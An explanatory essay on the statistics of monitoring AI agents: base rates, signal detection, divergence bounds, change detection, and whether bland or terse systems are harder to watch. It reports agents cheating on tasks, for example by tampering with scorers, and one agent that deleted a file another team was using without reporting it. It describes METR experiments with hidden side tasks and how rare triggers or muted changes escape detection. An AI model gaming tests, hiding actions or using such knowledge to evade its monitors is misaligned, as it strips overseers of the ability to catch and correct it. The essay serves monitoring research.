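# Why Some AI Systems May Be Intrinsically Harder to Monitor Than Others

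## What makes a system hard to monitor

Monitoring an AI system means examining what it does and deciding, case by case, whether to raise an alarm. The monitor may be a program that scores each action or a person who reads a log. Developers monitor AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because nobody can yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes a now common arrangement. A large language model (LLM) reviews the agent's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it writes out its reasoning), or both, so that the developer can block a harmful action before it takes effect.

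Taylor and colleagues call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable, and they find that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening in frontier models. Two systems that misbehave equally often may still differ in monitorability. A monitor that looks for unusual behaviour has to know what is usual, so a system whose ordinary behaviour varies a great deal might be harder to monitor than one that does much the same thing every time. A system might also be hard to monitor because it shows very little of what it does.

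### Unusual behaviour and known faults

Computer security researchers, who have worked on automated monitoring since about 1980, distinguish two main strategies. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) defines signature detection as using a program to search for matches to a description of undesirable behaviour that someone has written in advance. It defines anomaly detection as using a program to treat anything unusual for a given user or machine as suspect, without a description of any particular fault.

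Searching for known faults is fast, and *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of university lecture slides, notes that it usually raises very few false alarms. It has trouble with anything new, whereas anomaly detection can in principle catch new kinds of attack, as well as misuse of legitimate privileges, which is hard to define in a rule. The slides also list the option of specifying everything a program may do and treating the rest as an error. This suits a narrow program such as rdist, a Unix utility for copying files, because its permitted file operations fit on a few lines. The permitted actions of an agent that writes code, sends email and browses the web cannot be listed so briefly.

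An LLM that reviews an agent's work probably falls between these strategies. Its instructions may name certain kinds of misconduct, but it can also react to a step that merely looks odd for the task.

Anomaly detection needs a baseline, which is a record or statistical model of normal behaviour. The simplest version in Beznosov's slides tracks one quantity, such as network load, while the system is in a normal state. It computes the mean and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a value from the mean) and raises an alarm whenever a later value is more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. If normal values follow a bell curve, about 5% of them will set off the alarm with a limit of two standard deviations, and about 0.3% with a limit of three.

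A baseline can also describe sequences, by recording which operation tends to follow which. Beznosov gives an example in which the record of normal behaviour consists of two sentences, "how is it going?" and "the sky is blue". A model that looks back only one word will accept "how is blue" as normal, because "how is" and "is blue" both occur in the record. A model that looks back two words has a better baseline and will flag the same phrase.

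### Two curves and a threshold

Whatever the baseline, a monitor of this kind usually gives each case a score, which is higher the more suspicious the case looks. Signal detection theory, which radar engineers began and psychologists later took up, is a standard way to describe what happens next.

In a simple model, the scores of harmless cases form a bell curve, and the scores of harmful cases form a second bell curve of the same width, some distance to the right. The two overlap because some harmless behaviour looks odd and some harmful behaviour looks ordinary. The monitor flags every case that scores above a cutoff, called the criterion. The hit rate is the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Each rate corresponds to the part of that group's curve to the right of the criterion.

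Moving the line to the left raises both rates, and moving it to the right lowers both. Hits can increase without more false alarms only if the curves move apart or become narrower. The statistic d′ (d-prime) measures this separation as the distance between the centres of the curves divided by their standard deviation. A nervous reviewer and a relaxed one may have the same d′ and differ only in where they draw the line.

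Moving the line all the way from right to left and plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each position gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a monitor that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

In two hypothetical systems, harmful behaviour raises the score by 2 units on average. Normal scores have a standard deviation of 1 in the steady system, so d′ is 2, and a standard deviation of 4 in the variable system, so d′ is 0.5. A monitor that may flag only 1% of harmless cases has to set its threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. In the steady system, that is 2.33 units above the harmless average and a third of a standard deviation above the harmful average, so about 37%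 of harmful cases exceed the threshold. In the variable system, the threshold is 9.3 units above the harmless average, and only about 3% of harmful cases exceed it.

The same calculation for other limits on false alarms gives these hit rates:

| False alarms allowed | Hits, standard deviation 1 | Hits, standard deviation 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 22% |
| 1% | 37% | 3% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 0.5% |
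| 0.001% | 1.2% | 0.008% |

The AUROC is 0.92 for the steady system and 0.64 for the variable one. These figures look less far apart than the hit rates do, because the AUROC averages over all positions of the line, including many that no operator would tolerate. At 10% false alarms the monitor catches between three and four times as many cases in the steady system. At 0.001% it catches about 140 times as many. (The figures in the bottom row depend heavily on the assumption of a bell curve. Real scores often have more extreme values than a bell curve allows, as Beznosov also warns.)

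### How often the system misbehaves

How much an individual alarm can be trusted depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are bad. People tend to leave the base rate out when they judge what an alarm means, and neither d′ nor the ROC curve depends on it.

Axelsson explains the error with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both sick and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of those test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 9,999 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

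The article then applies this to a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day, of which two are intrusions. If a monitor catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms are true. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, the staff receive about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms are true. The hit rate matters much less, because lowering it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces the share of true alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system, and cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most operators lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false.

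Some base rates for AI agents are now public. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, records the results of safety tests, including one that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a Gray Swan figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

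Suppose the same monitor watches both models, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If *b* is the base rate, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

In 10,000 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra cheats 80 times. The monitor catches 72 of these and also flags 99 honest runs, so about 42% of its alarms are correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats 6,280 times in the same number of runs. The monitor catches 5,652 of these and flags 37 honest runs, so about 99% of its alarms are correct. The monitor catches 90% of cheating and flags about 1% of honest runs for both systems, but its alarms are less reliable for Astra because Astra cheats less often.

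Better behavior does not imply that a system is harder to monitor. The absence of an alarm is much stronger evidence of honesty for the better-behaved system. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the GPT-6.2 Astra runs that the monitor passes involve cheating, compared with about one in seven for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The practical difficulty is that people who review alarms from a well-behaved system will spend more than half their time on honest runs, and may stop looking carefully.

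These base rates are uncertain. Faisal reports that the interval around the 4.1% figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Across that range, the share of the above monitor's alarms that are true goes from 52% to 88%. Estimating base rates is also somewhat circular, because counting misbehaviour at scale generally requires a monitor. UK AISI used an automated LLM monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations and treats the results as lower bounds, since the monitor may miss some instances. This is reasonable if false alarms are very rare, and the institute revised the monitor several times to reduce them. Otherwise, the count can be too high. The monitor in the example would flag 1.7% of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs, twice the true rate.

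The spread of normal behaviour also matters more when harm is rare. The operator then has to set a strict criterion to keep false alarms manageable, and the lower rows of the table show that a variable baseline impairs monitoring most when the criterion is strict.

### Bland systems and terse systems

Two properties of a system's policy are easy to confuse because both make the system look quiet. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that a system uses to turn inputs into outputs.

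A policy is bland if its outputs vary little from one occasion or input to the next. Entropy measures this variation. It is zero when the output is always the same and grows as the output becomes less predictable. A policy is terse if it produces little observable output per task, however much that output varies. A customer-service program that answers every enquiry with the same four polite paragraphs is bland but not terse. A program that plays a guessing game by naming one random number is terse but not bland. A smoke alarm is both, and a chatbot that writes long stories in many styles is neither.

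Blandness makes the harmless curve narrower, which helps the monitor as long as harmful behaviour still moves the score by the same amount. The worked example assumed a shift of 2 units for both systems, but real systems may not work that way. Suppose a very bland system has a standard deviation of 0.25. If harmful behaviour still moves its score by 2 units, d′ is 8 and the monitor catches practically every case. If the system's harmful behaviour is as muted as everything else it does, and moves the score by only half a unit, d′ is 2 again and the monitor catches 37%, the same as before. If the shift is smaller still, the bland system is the harder one to monitor. Judging how hard a system is to monitor therefore requires knowing how far harmful behaviour moves its score, as well as how much the score normally varies.

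Terseness limits how much material goes into each score. For example, suppose a program screens loan applications and outputs only "approve" or "refuse". A monitor that has only this output cannot distinguish a corrupt approval from an honest one. If the program approves just as often when it is corrupt as when it is honest, the two curves coincide, d′ is zero, and the monitor can only guess, however steady the program's record has been. Most terse systems are less extreme, and a monitor can often combine many short outputs into one judgement. The number it needs, or sample size, depends on divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are.

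Blandness also depends partly on what the monitor can see. A pocket calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, but its answers vary from sum to sum. A monitor who sees both the sums and the answers has an exact baseline for every case and will notice a single wrong digit, while one who sees only the answers sees numbers that seem arbitrary.

### What counts as intrinsic

A monitor can fail for reasons unrelated to the system it watches. It may be a poor monitor, like the word model that accepted "how is blue", or it may have poor access, like the person who sees the calculator's answers without the sums. From here on, a difficulty is called intrinsic if even the best possible monitor with the same access would face it.

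A monitor is "best possible" if no other monitor with the same false-alarm rate has a higher hit rate. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a monitor meets this standard if it divides the probability of seeing the behaviour when the system is misbehaving by the probability of seeing it when the system is not, and raises the alarm when this ratio is large. With two bell curves of equal width, the ratio rises steadily with the score, so a simple cutoff on the score is already the best method. The figures of 37% and 3% are therefore ceilings for any monitor that uses only the score.

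An anomaly detector will often fall short of such a ceiling because it has a model of normal behaviour but none of misbehaviour. Its model may not include whether harm will raise or lower the score. If it splits its 1% false-alarm rate between unusually high and unusually low scores, as the detector with a limit on both sides does, its hit rate drops from 37% to 28% on the steady system and from about 3% to 2% on the variable one. This loss comes from the detection method, and the gap between the two systems remains without it.

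The words "with the same access" matter just as much, because a fair comparison of two systems has to use the same kind of observation for both. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, treats monitorability as a property of an observation and defines it as the degree to which the observation allows one to identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The observation might be a set of actions, or the activations (internal numerical states) at one layer of the network. On this definition, the same model can be easy to monitor from one kind of observation and hard to monitor from another.

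Experiments show the need to control for both the monitor's strength and how much it can see of the agent. *Progress Report* (2026) summarises work in which the evaluation organisation METR had AI agents attempt a hidden side task alongside an ordinary one, while another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be pursuing something else. Detection accuracy depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. METR also measured what changed when the monitor could read the agent's reasoning. A low detection rate in one such experiment could therefore result from a weak monitor, limited access or an opaque agent, and it would be impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

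Counts of alarms in everyday use are even harder to interpret, because the number of true flags is the product of how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This suggests that the newer model misbehaves less, and a separate set of OpenAI alignment tests supports that reading. But if the newer model's misbehaviour were also harder to detect, the count would fall further than the misbehaviour itself.

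Two intuitions about monitoring quiet systems conflict. One is that a steady baseline makes deviations stand out. If a colleague who answers every message with the same courteous line writes three angry pages one day, everybody will be alarmed, but nobody would notice this in a colleague who is always erratic. The other is that a system that shows little gives observers no information. A card player with a fixed expression is hard to read because the expression stays the same whether the hand is good or bad.

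Systems that behave equally uniformly can differ in how much their internal changes affect their output. If these changes usually show in the output, a monitor with a fixed false-alarm rate should catch a larger share of them as normal behaviour becomes more uniform. If they usually stay hidden, that share should stay flat or fall. Terse systems need a separate test that varies the amount of output while holding its variability constant.

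## When variability hides a change and when it reveals one

Both intuitions about quiet systems have exact counterparts in statistics. The theory of hypothesis testing sets limits on how well any monitor, whether a skilled reviewer or a program, can detect a change from a given set of outputs. Those limits depend on how variable the baseline is, and a variable baseline can either hide a change or make it easier to see.

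Let *P* be the probability distribution of a system's outputs while it behaves normally, and let *Q* be the distribution after the system has changed. Suppose for now that the monitor knows both distributions and that each output is independent of the others. Both assumptions make monitoring look easier than it is, since real monitors seldom know *Q* and real outputs often depend on each other.

### The best possible monitor

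The best possible monitor raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio *Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*) of an output *x* exceeds a cutoff. This follows from the lemma that Neyman and Pearson (1933) introduced in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*.

Take a system with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability when normal | Probability when changed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
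| A | 90% | 80% | 0.89 |
| B | 9% | 10% | 1.1 |
| C | 1% | 10% | 10 |

A monitor allowed to flag 1% of harmless cases should use its whole allowance on C, which gives a hit rate of 10%. If the allowance rises to 5%, the monitor should flag every C and a random four-ninths of the Bs, which raises its hit rate to about 14%. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a short proof that amounts to an exchange argument. Outputs above the cutoff produce more hits per false alarm than outputs below it, so a monitor that flags some outputs below the cutoff in place of some above it, at the same false-alarm rate, can only lose hits.

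A rare output is not always evidence that the system has changed. If the system also produced an output D once in 1,000 cases, whether or not it had changed, the likelihood ratio of D would be 1 and the best monitor would ignore it. An anomaly detector that ranks outputs only by rarity would flag D before C.

Every monitor flags some set of outputs. Its hit rate is the probability of those outputs under *Q*, and its false-alarm rate is their probability under *P*. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest possible gap between the two rates. In the example, the best choice is to flag B and C, which catches 20% of bad cases and flags 10% of harmless ones, so the distance is 0.10. In the earlier example with bell curves, the distance is 0.68 for the steady system (standard deviation 1) and 0.20 for the variable one (standard deviation 4). Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) point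 out in *Information Theory* that if the distance is zero, no test does better than random guessing.

Like the AUROC, the total variation distance can overstate how useful a monitor is, because the widest gap between the detection rate and the false-alarm rate may occur when false alarms are impractically frequent. In the steady system, the gap of 68 percentage points requires a false-alarm rate of 16%. If the false-alarm rate is limited to 1%, the gap is only 36 points.

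### How many observations a monitor needs

One output is often too little to go on. For long records, the useful measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the baseline from the changed behaviour:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) ln[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence takes the logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under normal behaviour than under changed behaviour, and averages this over the outputs of the normal system. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

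The Chernoff–Stein lemma connects this quantity to the miss rate, which is the share of bad cases that the monitor fails to flag. Suppose the monitor keeps its false-alarm rate below some fixed level. After *n* independent outputs, the lowest miss rate that it can achieve is roughly *e*^(−*nD*). The reasoning takes two steps:

- In a long record from the normal system, the average log ratio settles near *D*. The monitor can therefore pass records whose average is close to *D* or higher, flag the rest, and rarely flag a normal record.
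- A record with a total log ratio of *nD* is, by definition, *e*^(*nD*) times more probable under normal behaviour than under changed behaviour. The changed system therefore produces a record that passes with a probability of at most about *e*^(−*nD*).

This gives a rule of thumb for the sample size. To cut misses to 1%, a monitor needs about ln(100)/*D*, or 4.6/*D*, observations.

The rule is correct only to first order because it omits the permitted false-alarm rate. An exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare (2016) gives the next term, which grows with the square root of *n* and is larger when the operator tolerates fewer false alarms. *Asymptotic Estimates in Information Theory with Non-Vanishing Error Probabilities* (Tan, 2015) attributes the underlying result to the mathematician Volker Strassen. A monitor with a strict limit on false alarms will therefore need more observations than the rule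 gives.

### When variance hides a change

Suppose outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the change moves its centre by δ without altering its width. The log ratio of the two curves at any point *x* is then a straight-line function of *x*, and its average over normal outputs is

*D* = δ²/(2σ²).

The divergence is half the square of d′. The variance σ² is in the denominator, so a more variable baseline makes the same shift harder to detect. The divergence is 2 for the steady system and 0.125 for the variable one, so by the rule of thumb a monitor needs about three outputs from the steady system and about 37 from the variable one.

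The difference grows if the system misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose one output in 100 comes from the shifted curve and the other 99 are normal. The divergence, computed numerically, is then about 0.00097 for the steady system and 0.000014 for the variable one. Cutting misses to 1% takes about 4,700 outputs in the steady system and about 330,000 in the variable one, a ratio of about 70, up from 16. Some of the steady system's bad outputs fall where normal outputs almost never do, and a few of these are strong evidence, whereas nearly all of the variable system's bad outputs fall among normal ones.

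### When variance reveals a change

Many policies choose among options rather than producing a number on a scale. They give each option an internal score, called a logit, and convert the scores into probabilities. An LLM does this whenever it selects its next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual conversion, softmax, makes each option's probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score.

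With two options, only the difference between the scores matters. If *p* is the probability of the preferred option, a small increase *h* in its score raises *p* by about *h* × *p*(1 − *p*). The quantity *p*(1 − *p*) is also the variance of the output, if one option counts as 1 and the other as 0. It is 0.25 when *p* is 50% and 0.0099 when *p* is 99%. A change in the score therefore moves the output about 25 times less in the bland policy. The bland policy also has less noise, but its standard deviation is only about five times smaller, so the change is harder to detect overall. The divergence for small changes is approximately

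*D* ≈ *h*² × *p*(1 − *p*)/2.

The variance is now in the numerator. In a policy that almost always gives the same answer, a change in the scores barely shows.

In a policy that chooses its preferred option 50% of the time, raising that option's score by 0.5 increases its probability to 62.2%, and the exact divergence is about 0.031. In a policy that starts at 99%, the same change increases the probability only to 99.4%, and the divergence is about 0.0011. By the rule of thumb, a monitor needs about 150 observations to cut misses to 1% in the first policy and about 4,400 in the second. If it must also keep false alarms to 1%, it needs closer to 350 and 11,000, but the ratio is still about 30.

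These calculations measure Fisher information, which is how much one output reveals about a small change in a parameter of the system. Polyanskiy and Wu show that, for a small change *h*, the divergence is about half the Fisher information multiplied by *h*². The Fisher information is 1/σ² for the centre of a bell curve and *p*(1 − *p*) for the score in a choice between two options.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) derive the corresponding result for a choice among any number of tokens. They study how a customer could detect that a provider has altered the LLM behind an online service. They show that for small alterations, the performance of the best test depends on a single signal-to-noise ratio, which combines the alteration's effect on the logits with the covariance of the output, the many-option version of *p*(1 − *p*). A further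 factor depends on temperature, which controls how random the choice is. As the temperature approaches zero, a change becomes nearly undetectable unless two or more options tie for first place.

### Why the two cases disagree

The bell curve and the two-option policy seem to lead to opposite conclusions about whether a change is easier to detect in a bland system or a variable one. The conclusions differ because the bell-curve calculation compares systems whose outputs move by the same amount, while the two-option calculation compares systems whose internal scores move by the same amount.

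The two-option policy illustrates both assumptions. The last two rows of the table below change the probability of the preferred answer directly, by five percentage points, instead of changing its score.

| Baseline | Change | New probability | Divergence | Observations for 1% misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | score up 0.5 | 62.2% | 0.031 | 150 |
| 99% | score up 0.5 | 99.4% | 0.0011 | 4,400 |
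| 50% | probability down 5 points | 45% | 0.0050 | 920 |
| 99% | probability down 5 points | 94% | 0.033 | 140 |

The bland policy is about 30 times harder to monitor when the score changes by a given amount, but between six and seven times easier when the probability changes by a given amount. In the last row, the rare answer becomes six times as frequent, which even a small sample will usually show.

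Greater variability can also make a change to a bell curve easier to detect. Suppose a change shifts a system slightly towards higher outputs by multiplying the probability of each output *x* by *e*^(λ*x*) and then rescaling. Polyanskiy and Wu call this operation tilting. It moves the centre of a bell curve by λσ² without changing its width, so the divergence is λ²σ²/2, which increases with the variance σ². A more variable system has more high outputs whose probability tilting can raise.

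Between these extremes, the baseline's variability makes no difference to the monitor if the shift in the output is proportional to the standard deviation. Variability hides the change if the shift grows more slowly than the standard deviation as systems become more variable, and reveals it if the shift grows faster.

Whether variability hides or reveals a change in an AI agent probably depends on the kind of change. A fault that makes an agent delete a file in every hundredth task adds roughly the same thing to any agent's record, so it can be detected sooner in a record that otherwise varies little. Further training that slightly strengthens an existing tendency is more like a change in the scores, and it would have little visible effect on an agent that already chooses the same action nearly every time.

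The limiting case is a perfectly bland policy, which has zero entropy and always gives the same answer. A single different answer proves that something has changed, with no risk of a false alarm, but the monitor has to wait for one. If the changed system gives a different answer in 1% of cases, the monitor needs about 460 outputs to have a 99% chance of seeing one. If the change moves the scores without ever producing a different answer, the monitor can't detect it from the outputs.

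### Short outputs and summaries

By the chain rule for divergence, the divergence between the normal and changed systems over a whole transcript is the sum of contributions from each token, so a terse system's transcript has fewer contributions to add. Each contribution measures how differently the two systems would continue, given the text so far. The chain rule holds whether or not the tokens are independent.

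The total therefore cannot exceed the number of tokens multiplied by the largest contribution from any one token. Suppose two systems both provide a divergence of 0.01 per token, but the first writes 500 tokens per task and the second writes five. Each task then provides a divergence of 5 in the first system and 0.05 in the second. By the rule of thumb, cutting misses to 1% takes only one transcript from the first system but about 92 from the second.

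Pooling 92 transcripts only helps if the misbehaviour continues across them. If the terse system misbehaves once, the monitor has one transcript with a divergence of 0.05. An inequality in Polyanskiy and Wu implies that no monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% can then have a hit rate above about 8%.

Even five tokens can reveal a change if the normal system would almost never write them. A thousand tokens of boilerplate provide no evidence if the normal and changed systems would write them in the same way. The limit on how much evidence a short output can provide therefore depends on the evidence per token, which can differ greatly from one system to another.

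Under the data-processing inequality, transforming a system's output can't increase the divergence, provided the transformation does not depend on whether the system has changed. A summary of a transcript therefore can't contain more evidence of a change than the transcript itself, though it may contain as much. For example, when the system makes independent choices between two options, the count of each answer preserves all the evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends only on the counts.

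Cruder summaries can discard nearly all the evidence of a change, particularly for bland systems. A report that lists only the more frequent answer in each batch of 4,400 outputs will be the same before and after the change for the policy that moves from 99% to 99.4%. For the policy that moves from 50% to 62.2%, the report would still be of some use. A summary may also help a tired reader who would miss the important line in a long log. The inequality doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the best possible monitor, which reads everything and never tires.

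Additional access has the reverse effect. A monitor that sees an agent's chain of thought along with its actions has at least as much evidence as one that sees only the actions. The same is true of a monitor that sees a system's inputs as well as its outputs, as in the earlier pocket calculator example.

### Changes in the spread itself

A system can also become more or less variable while its average output stays the same. If the standard deviation of a bell curve changes by a factor *r*, the divergence is

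*D* = ln *r* + 1/(2*r*²) − 1/2.

The divergence depends only on the ratio *r*, so doubling the spread is equally easy to detect in a steady system and a variable one. Doubling gives a divergence of about 0.32, and a monitor needs about 14 outputs to cut misses to 1%. Halving the spread gives a divergence of about 0.81, and the monitor needs about six outputs.

The result is different when a fault adds the same amount of noise to both systems. Suppose the added noise is independent and has a variance of 1. The steady system's variance doubles from 1 to 2, and the monitor needs about 48 outputs to detect the change. In the variable system, the variance rises from 16 to 17, and the monitor needs about 5,100.

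A monitor can detect such changes only if it measures the right feature of the data. Polyanskiy and Wu compare two tests for a baseline with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first checks whether the average of the outputs is close to 0, and the second checks whether the average of their squares is close to 1. The first test works well for detecting a shift in the mean but is nearly useless for detecting a change in spread.

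A simple anomaly detector can miss a sudden drop in the variability of a system's outputs. With limits at two standard deviations, the detector normally flags about 5% of outputs. If the spread halves, the same limits lie four standard deviations out, and the detector flags fewer than one output in 10,000, even though the behaviour has changed a great deal. A monitor that also tracked the spread would detect the change within a few outputs.

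### Watching a system continuously

The calculations so far assume that the monitor receives a batch of *n* outputs that are either all normal or all changed. An operator watching a running system does not know when a change will occur and wants to learn of it soon afterwards.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, method for this problem. For each new output, the monitor adds ln[*Q*(*x*)/*P*(*x*)] to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, and if it rises above a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. While the system behaves normally, the total tends to drift downwards and keeps returning to zero. After the change, it climbs by an average of *D*(*Q*‖*P*) per output, which is the divergence with *P* and *Q* swapped.

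Raising the threshold makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The average delay grows in proportion to the threshold, because the total must rise further, while the average time between false alarms grows exponentially. Operators can therefore often make false alarms much rarer with a moderate increase in delay. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that, when false alarms are rare, no other procedure can have a substantially shorter worst-case delay.

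The two-option policy shows how blandness affects the trade-off. The delays below are approximate and again assume that the change raises one score by 0.5.

| Average outputs between false alarms | Delay from a 50% baseline | Delay from a 99% baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 160 outputs | 1,800 outputs |
| 1,000,000 | 310 outputs | 6,600 outputs |

At 20 decisions a day, the delays in the bottom row are about two weeks for the varied policy and about 11 months for the bland one. A terse system has a similar problem, because each task adds little to the running total. The operator may then have to accept either long delays or frequent false alarms.

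### When the assumptions fail

All these limits assume that *P* and *Q* are known. In practice, a monitor usually has only an estimate of the baseline and has to detect many possible changes. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (Lami, 2025) extends the lemma to cases where normal and changed behaviour are each a set of possible distributions, even when the changed distribution varies arbitrarily from one observation to the next. A guarantee that covers every combination is limited by the hardest one. If some harmful behaviour in the set closely resembles some normal behaviour, the guaranteed rate will be low, even if most harmful behaviour would be obvious.

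Learning the baseline also takes data. If a monitor estimates the mean of a bell curve from as many outputs as it later tests, it needs about twice as many test outputs as a monitor that already knows the mean. Low variability helps to some extent, because the monitor can estimate the average from fewer outputs, but rare outputs cause trouble. A policy that gives its usual answer 99% of the time has a 5% chance of giving only that answer in 300 trials. A monitor that then treated any other answer as impossible would raise a false alarm about once in every 100 outputs.

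The independence assumption is more convenient than realistic. Chauvin and colleagues analyze only the first token of each reply, because dependence between tokens makes the mathematics much harder. The lemma still holds in many cases where outputs are dependent. According to Polyanskiy and Wu, it extends to processes whose statistical properties are stable over time, with the long-run divergence per output replacing *D*.

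Dependence between outputs, however, changes how many a monitor needs. Suppose that each output on the bell curve has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and that the correlation halves with each further step. A monitor then needs about three times as many outputs to detect a shift in the mean as it would if they were independent, because neighbouring outputs partly repeat each other. Dependence can also provide evidence that isn't present in single outputs. A system that strictly alternates between "yes" and "no" gives each answer as often as one that tosses a coin, so only the order of the answers distinguishes them.

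The assumption of a fixed baseline may be the least realistic for deployed AI. Chauvin and colleagues list ordinary reasons why an LLM's outputs may shift, including new graphics chips, compiler optimisations and routing errors that send requests to misconfigured servers. None of these involves a change in the model's goals. A change detector will respond to them anyway, because it measures differences in outputs whether or not they are harmful.

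A drifting baseline also limits how much extra data can help. Suppose the steady system's mean output varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and harmful behaviour shifts it by 2 units. Averaging thousands of outputs from one week removes the variation within that week but not the variation between weeks. However many outputs the monitor collects that week, d′ cannot exceed 2, so a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate will catch at most 37% of harmful weeks. A system's outputs can therefore vary little on any given day while its baseline is still too unstable for sensitive monitoring.

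### Changes that never reach the output

Some internal changes do not affect a system's outputs. *P* and *Q* are then identical, so the monitor can only guess, as with the loan program that approves equally often when corrupt. This holds for both bland and variable baselines, and a longer record does not help because each output adds zero divergence.

A change can stay hidden even when a system's outputs are long and varied. For example, an agent might acquire a new response to one particular request but otherwise behave exactly as before. Until somebody makes that request, even a complete archive of the agent's outputs contains no trace of the change. If the request comes up once in 10,000 tasks, only one task in 10,000 will provide evidence of the change.

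A change that variability hides in an agent's outputs may still be visible in its internal states. Each output is computed from those states, so by the data-processing inequality it can contain no more evidence of a change in an earlier state than that state does, provided the later steps work as before. The internal state may contain much more. A monitor with access to the agent's activations could in principle detect a change that has not affected any output, but it would need a baseline for those activations and would also have to account for their variability.

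## What studies of low-variance baselines found

In theory, a steady baseline makes a change easier to detect if the change moves the output by a fixed amount, and harder if the change acts on internal scores that hardly affect the output. Researchers in computer security, medicine and genomics have faced both situations. They measured how variable their baselines were and could check, at least partly, whether low variability helped.

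### Regularity in computer logs

*Information-Theoretic Measures for Anomaly Detection* (Lee and Xiang, 2001) proposed using entropy to predict how well an anomaly detector would work on a given log. In the limiting case, a user runs only the command "mail". This user's log has zero entropy, and a detector can monitor it with a single rule that flags any other command. Monitoring a user who runs many different commands requires a more complex model, which will probably make more mistakes.

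What the rule can catch depends on what the log records. If someone takes over the account and starts a file transfer, a new command appears in the log and the rule flags it. If they email confidential documents instead, the log shows only another "mail" entry, which the rule doesn't flag.

For sequences of events, Lee and Xiang used conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain the next event remains given the events just before it. They tested it on logs of sendmail, a program that delivers email on Unix machines. The logs list system calls, which are the program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. Lee and Xiang trained a classifier to predict each call from the preceding ones and repeated this for sequences of 3 to 19 calls. Conditional entropy fell as the sequences grew longer and was very small once they reached six or seven calls. The classifier's error rate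 on normal logs followed the same trend.

This agreement is partly true by definition, because conditional entropy measures how hard the next call is to predict. Lee and Xiang acknowledge that readers may find their results obvious. The comparison with seven logs recorded during attacks is more informative. The classifier made many more errors on these logs, and beyond a length of six, the error rates for normal and attack logs did not overlap. Single errors also occurred in normal logs, so Lee and Xiang recommend raising an alarm only when the error rate over a whole log is high.

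A regular training log did not guarantee good results on later logs. Lee and Xiang used a form of divergence to compare training data with later data in a second set of sendmail logs. For outgoing mail, the two were similar, and the classifier did about as well on the later logs as on the training logs. For incoming mail, they differed more, and the error rate was clearly higher on the later logs, although both the training and later logs contained only normal behaviour.

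Regularity also depended on how the researchers described events. Adding the file involved in each system call made the next event slightly easier to predict, but only after they had replaced the file names with the labels "system", "user" and "other". Many of the files were temporary and had unique names, so the full names would have made ordinary behaviour look irregular.

Lee and Xiang then analyzed four days of traffic on a simulated military network with hundreds of machines. The entropy of Thursday's connection records was 7.4 bits, about as unpredictable as a choice among 167 equally likely kinds of connection. When they split the records by destination machine, the average entropy was 3.0 bits, equivalent to a choice among about eight. Entropy fell less on the other three days, for example from 5.8 to 3.1 bits on Monday. Much of the apparent variability came from mixing the records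 of machines that were each fairly regular.

Models built on the split data also made fewer errors on normal traffic, but some of the improvement may reflect an easier task. The classifier predicted the destination machine in the unsplit data, the type of service in the data for each machine, and a connection's status flag in the data for each service. Status flags were easy to predict anyway. Lee and Xiang also found that conditional entropy was less clearly related to errors here than in the sendmail logs.

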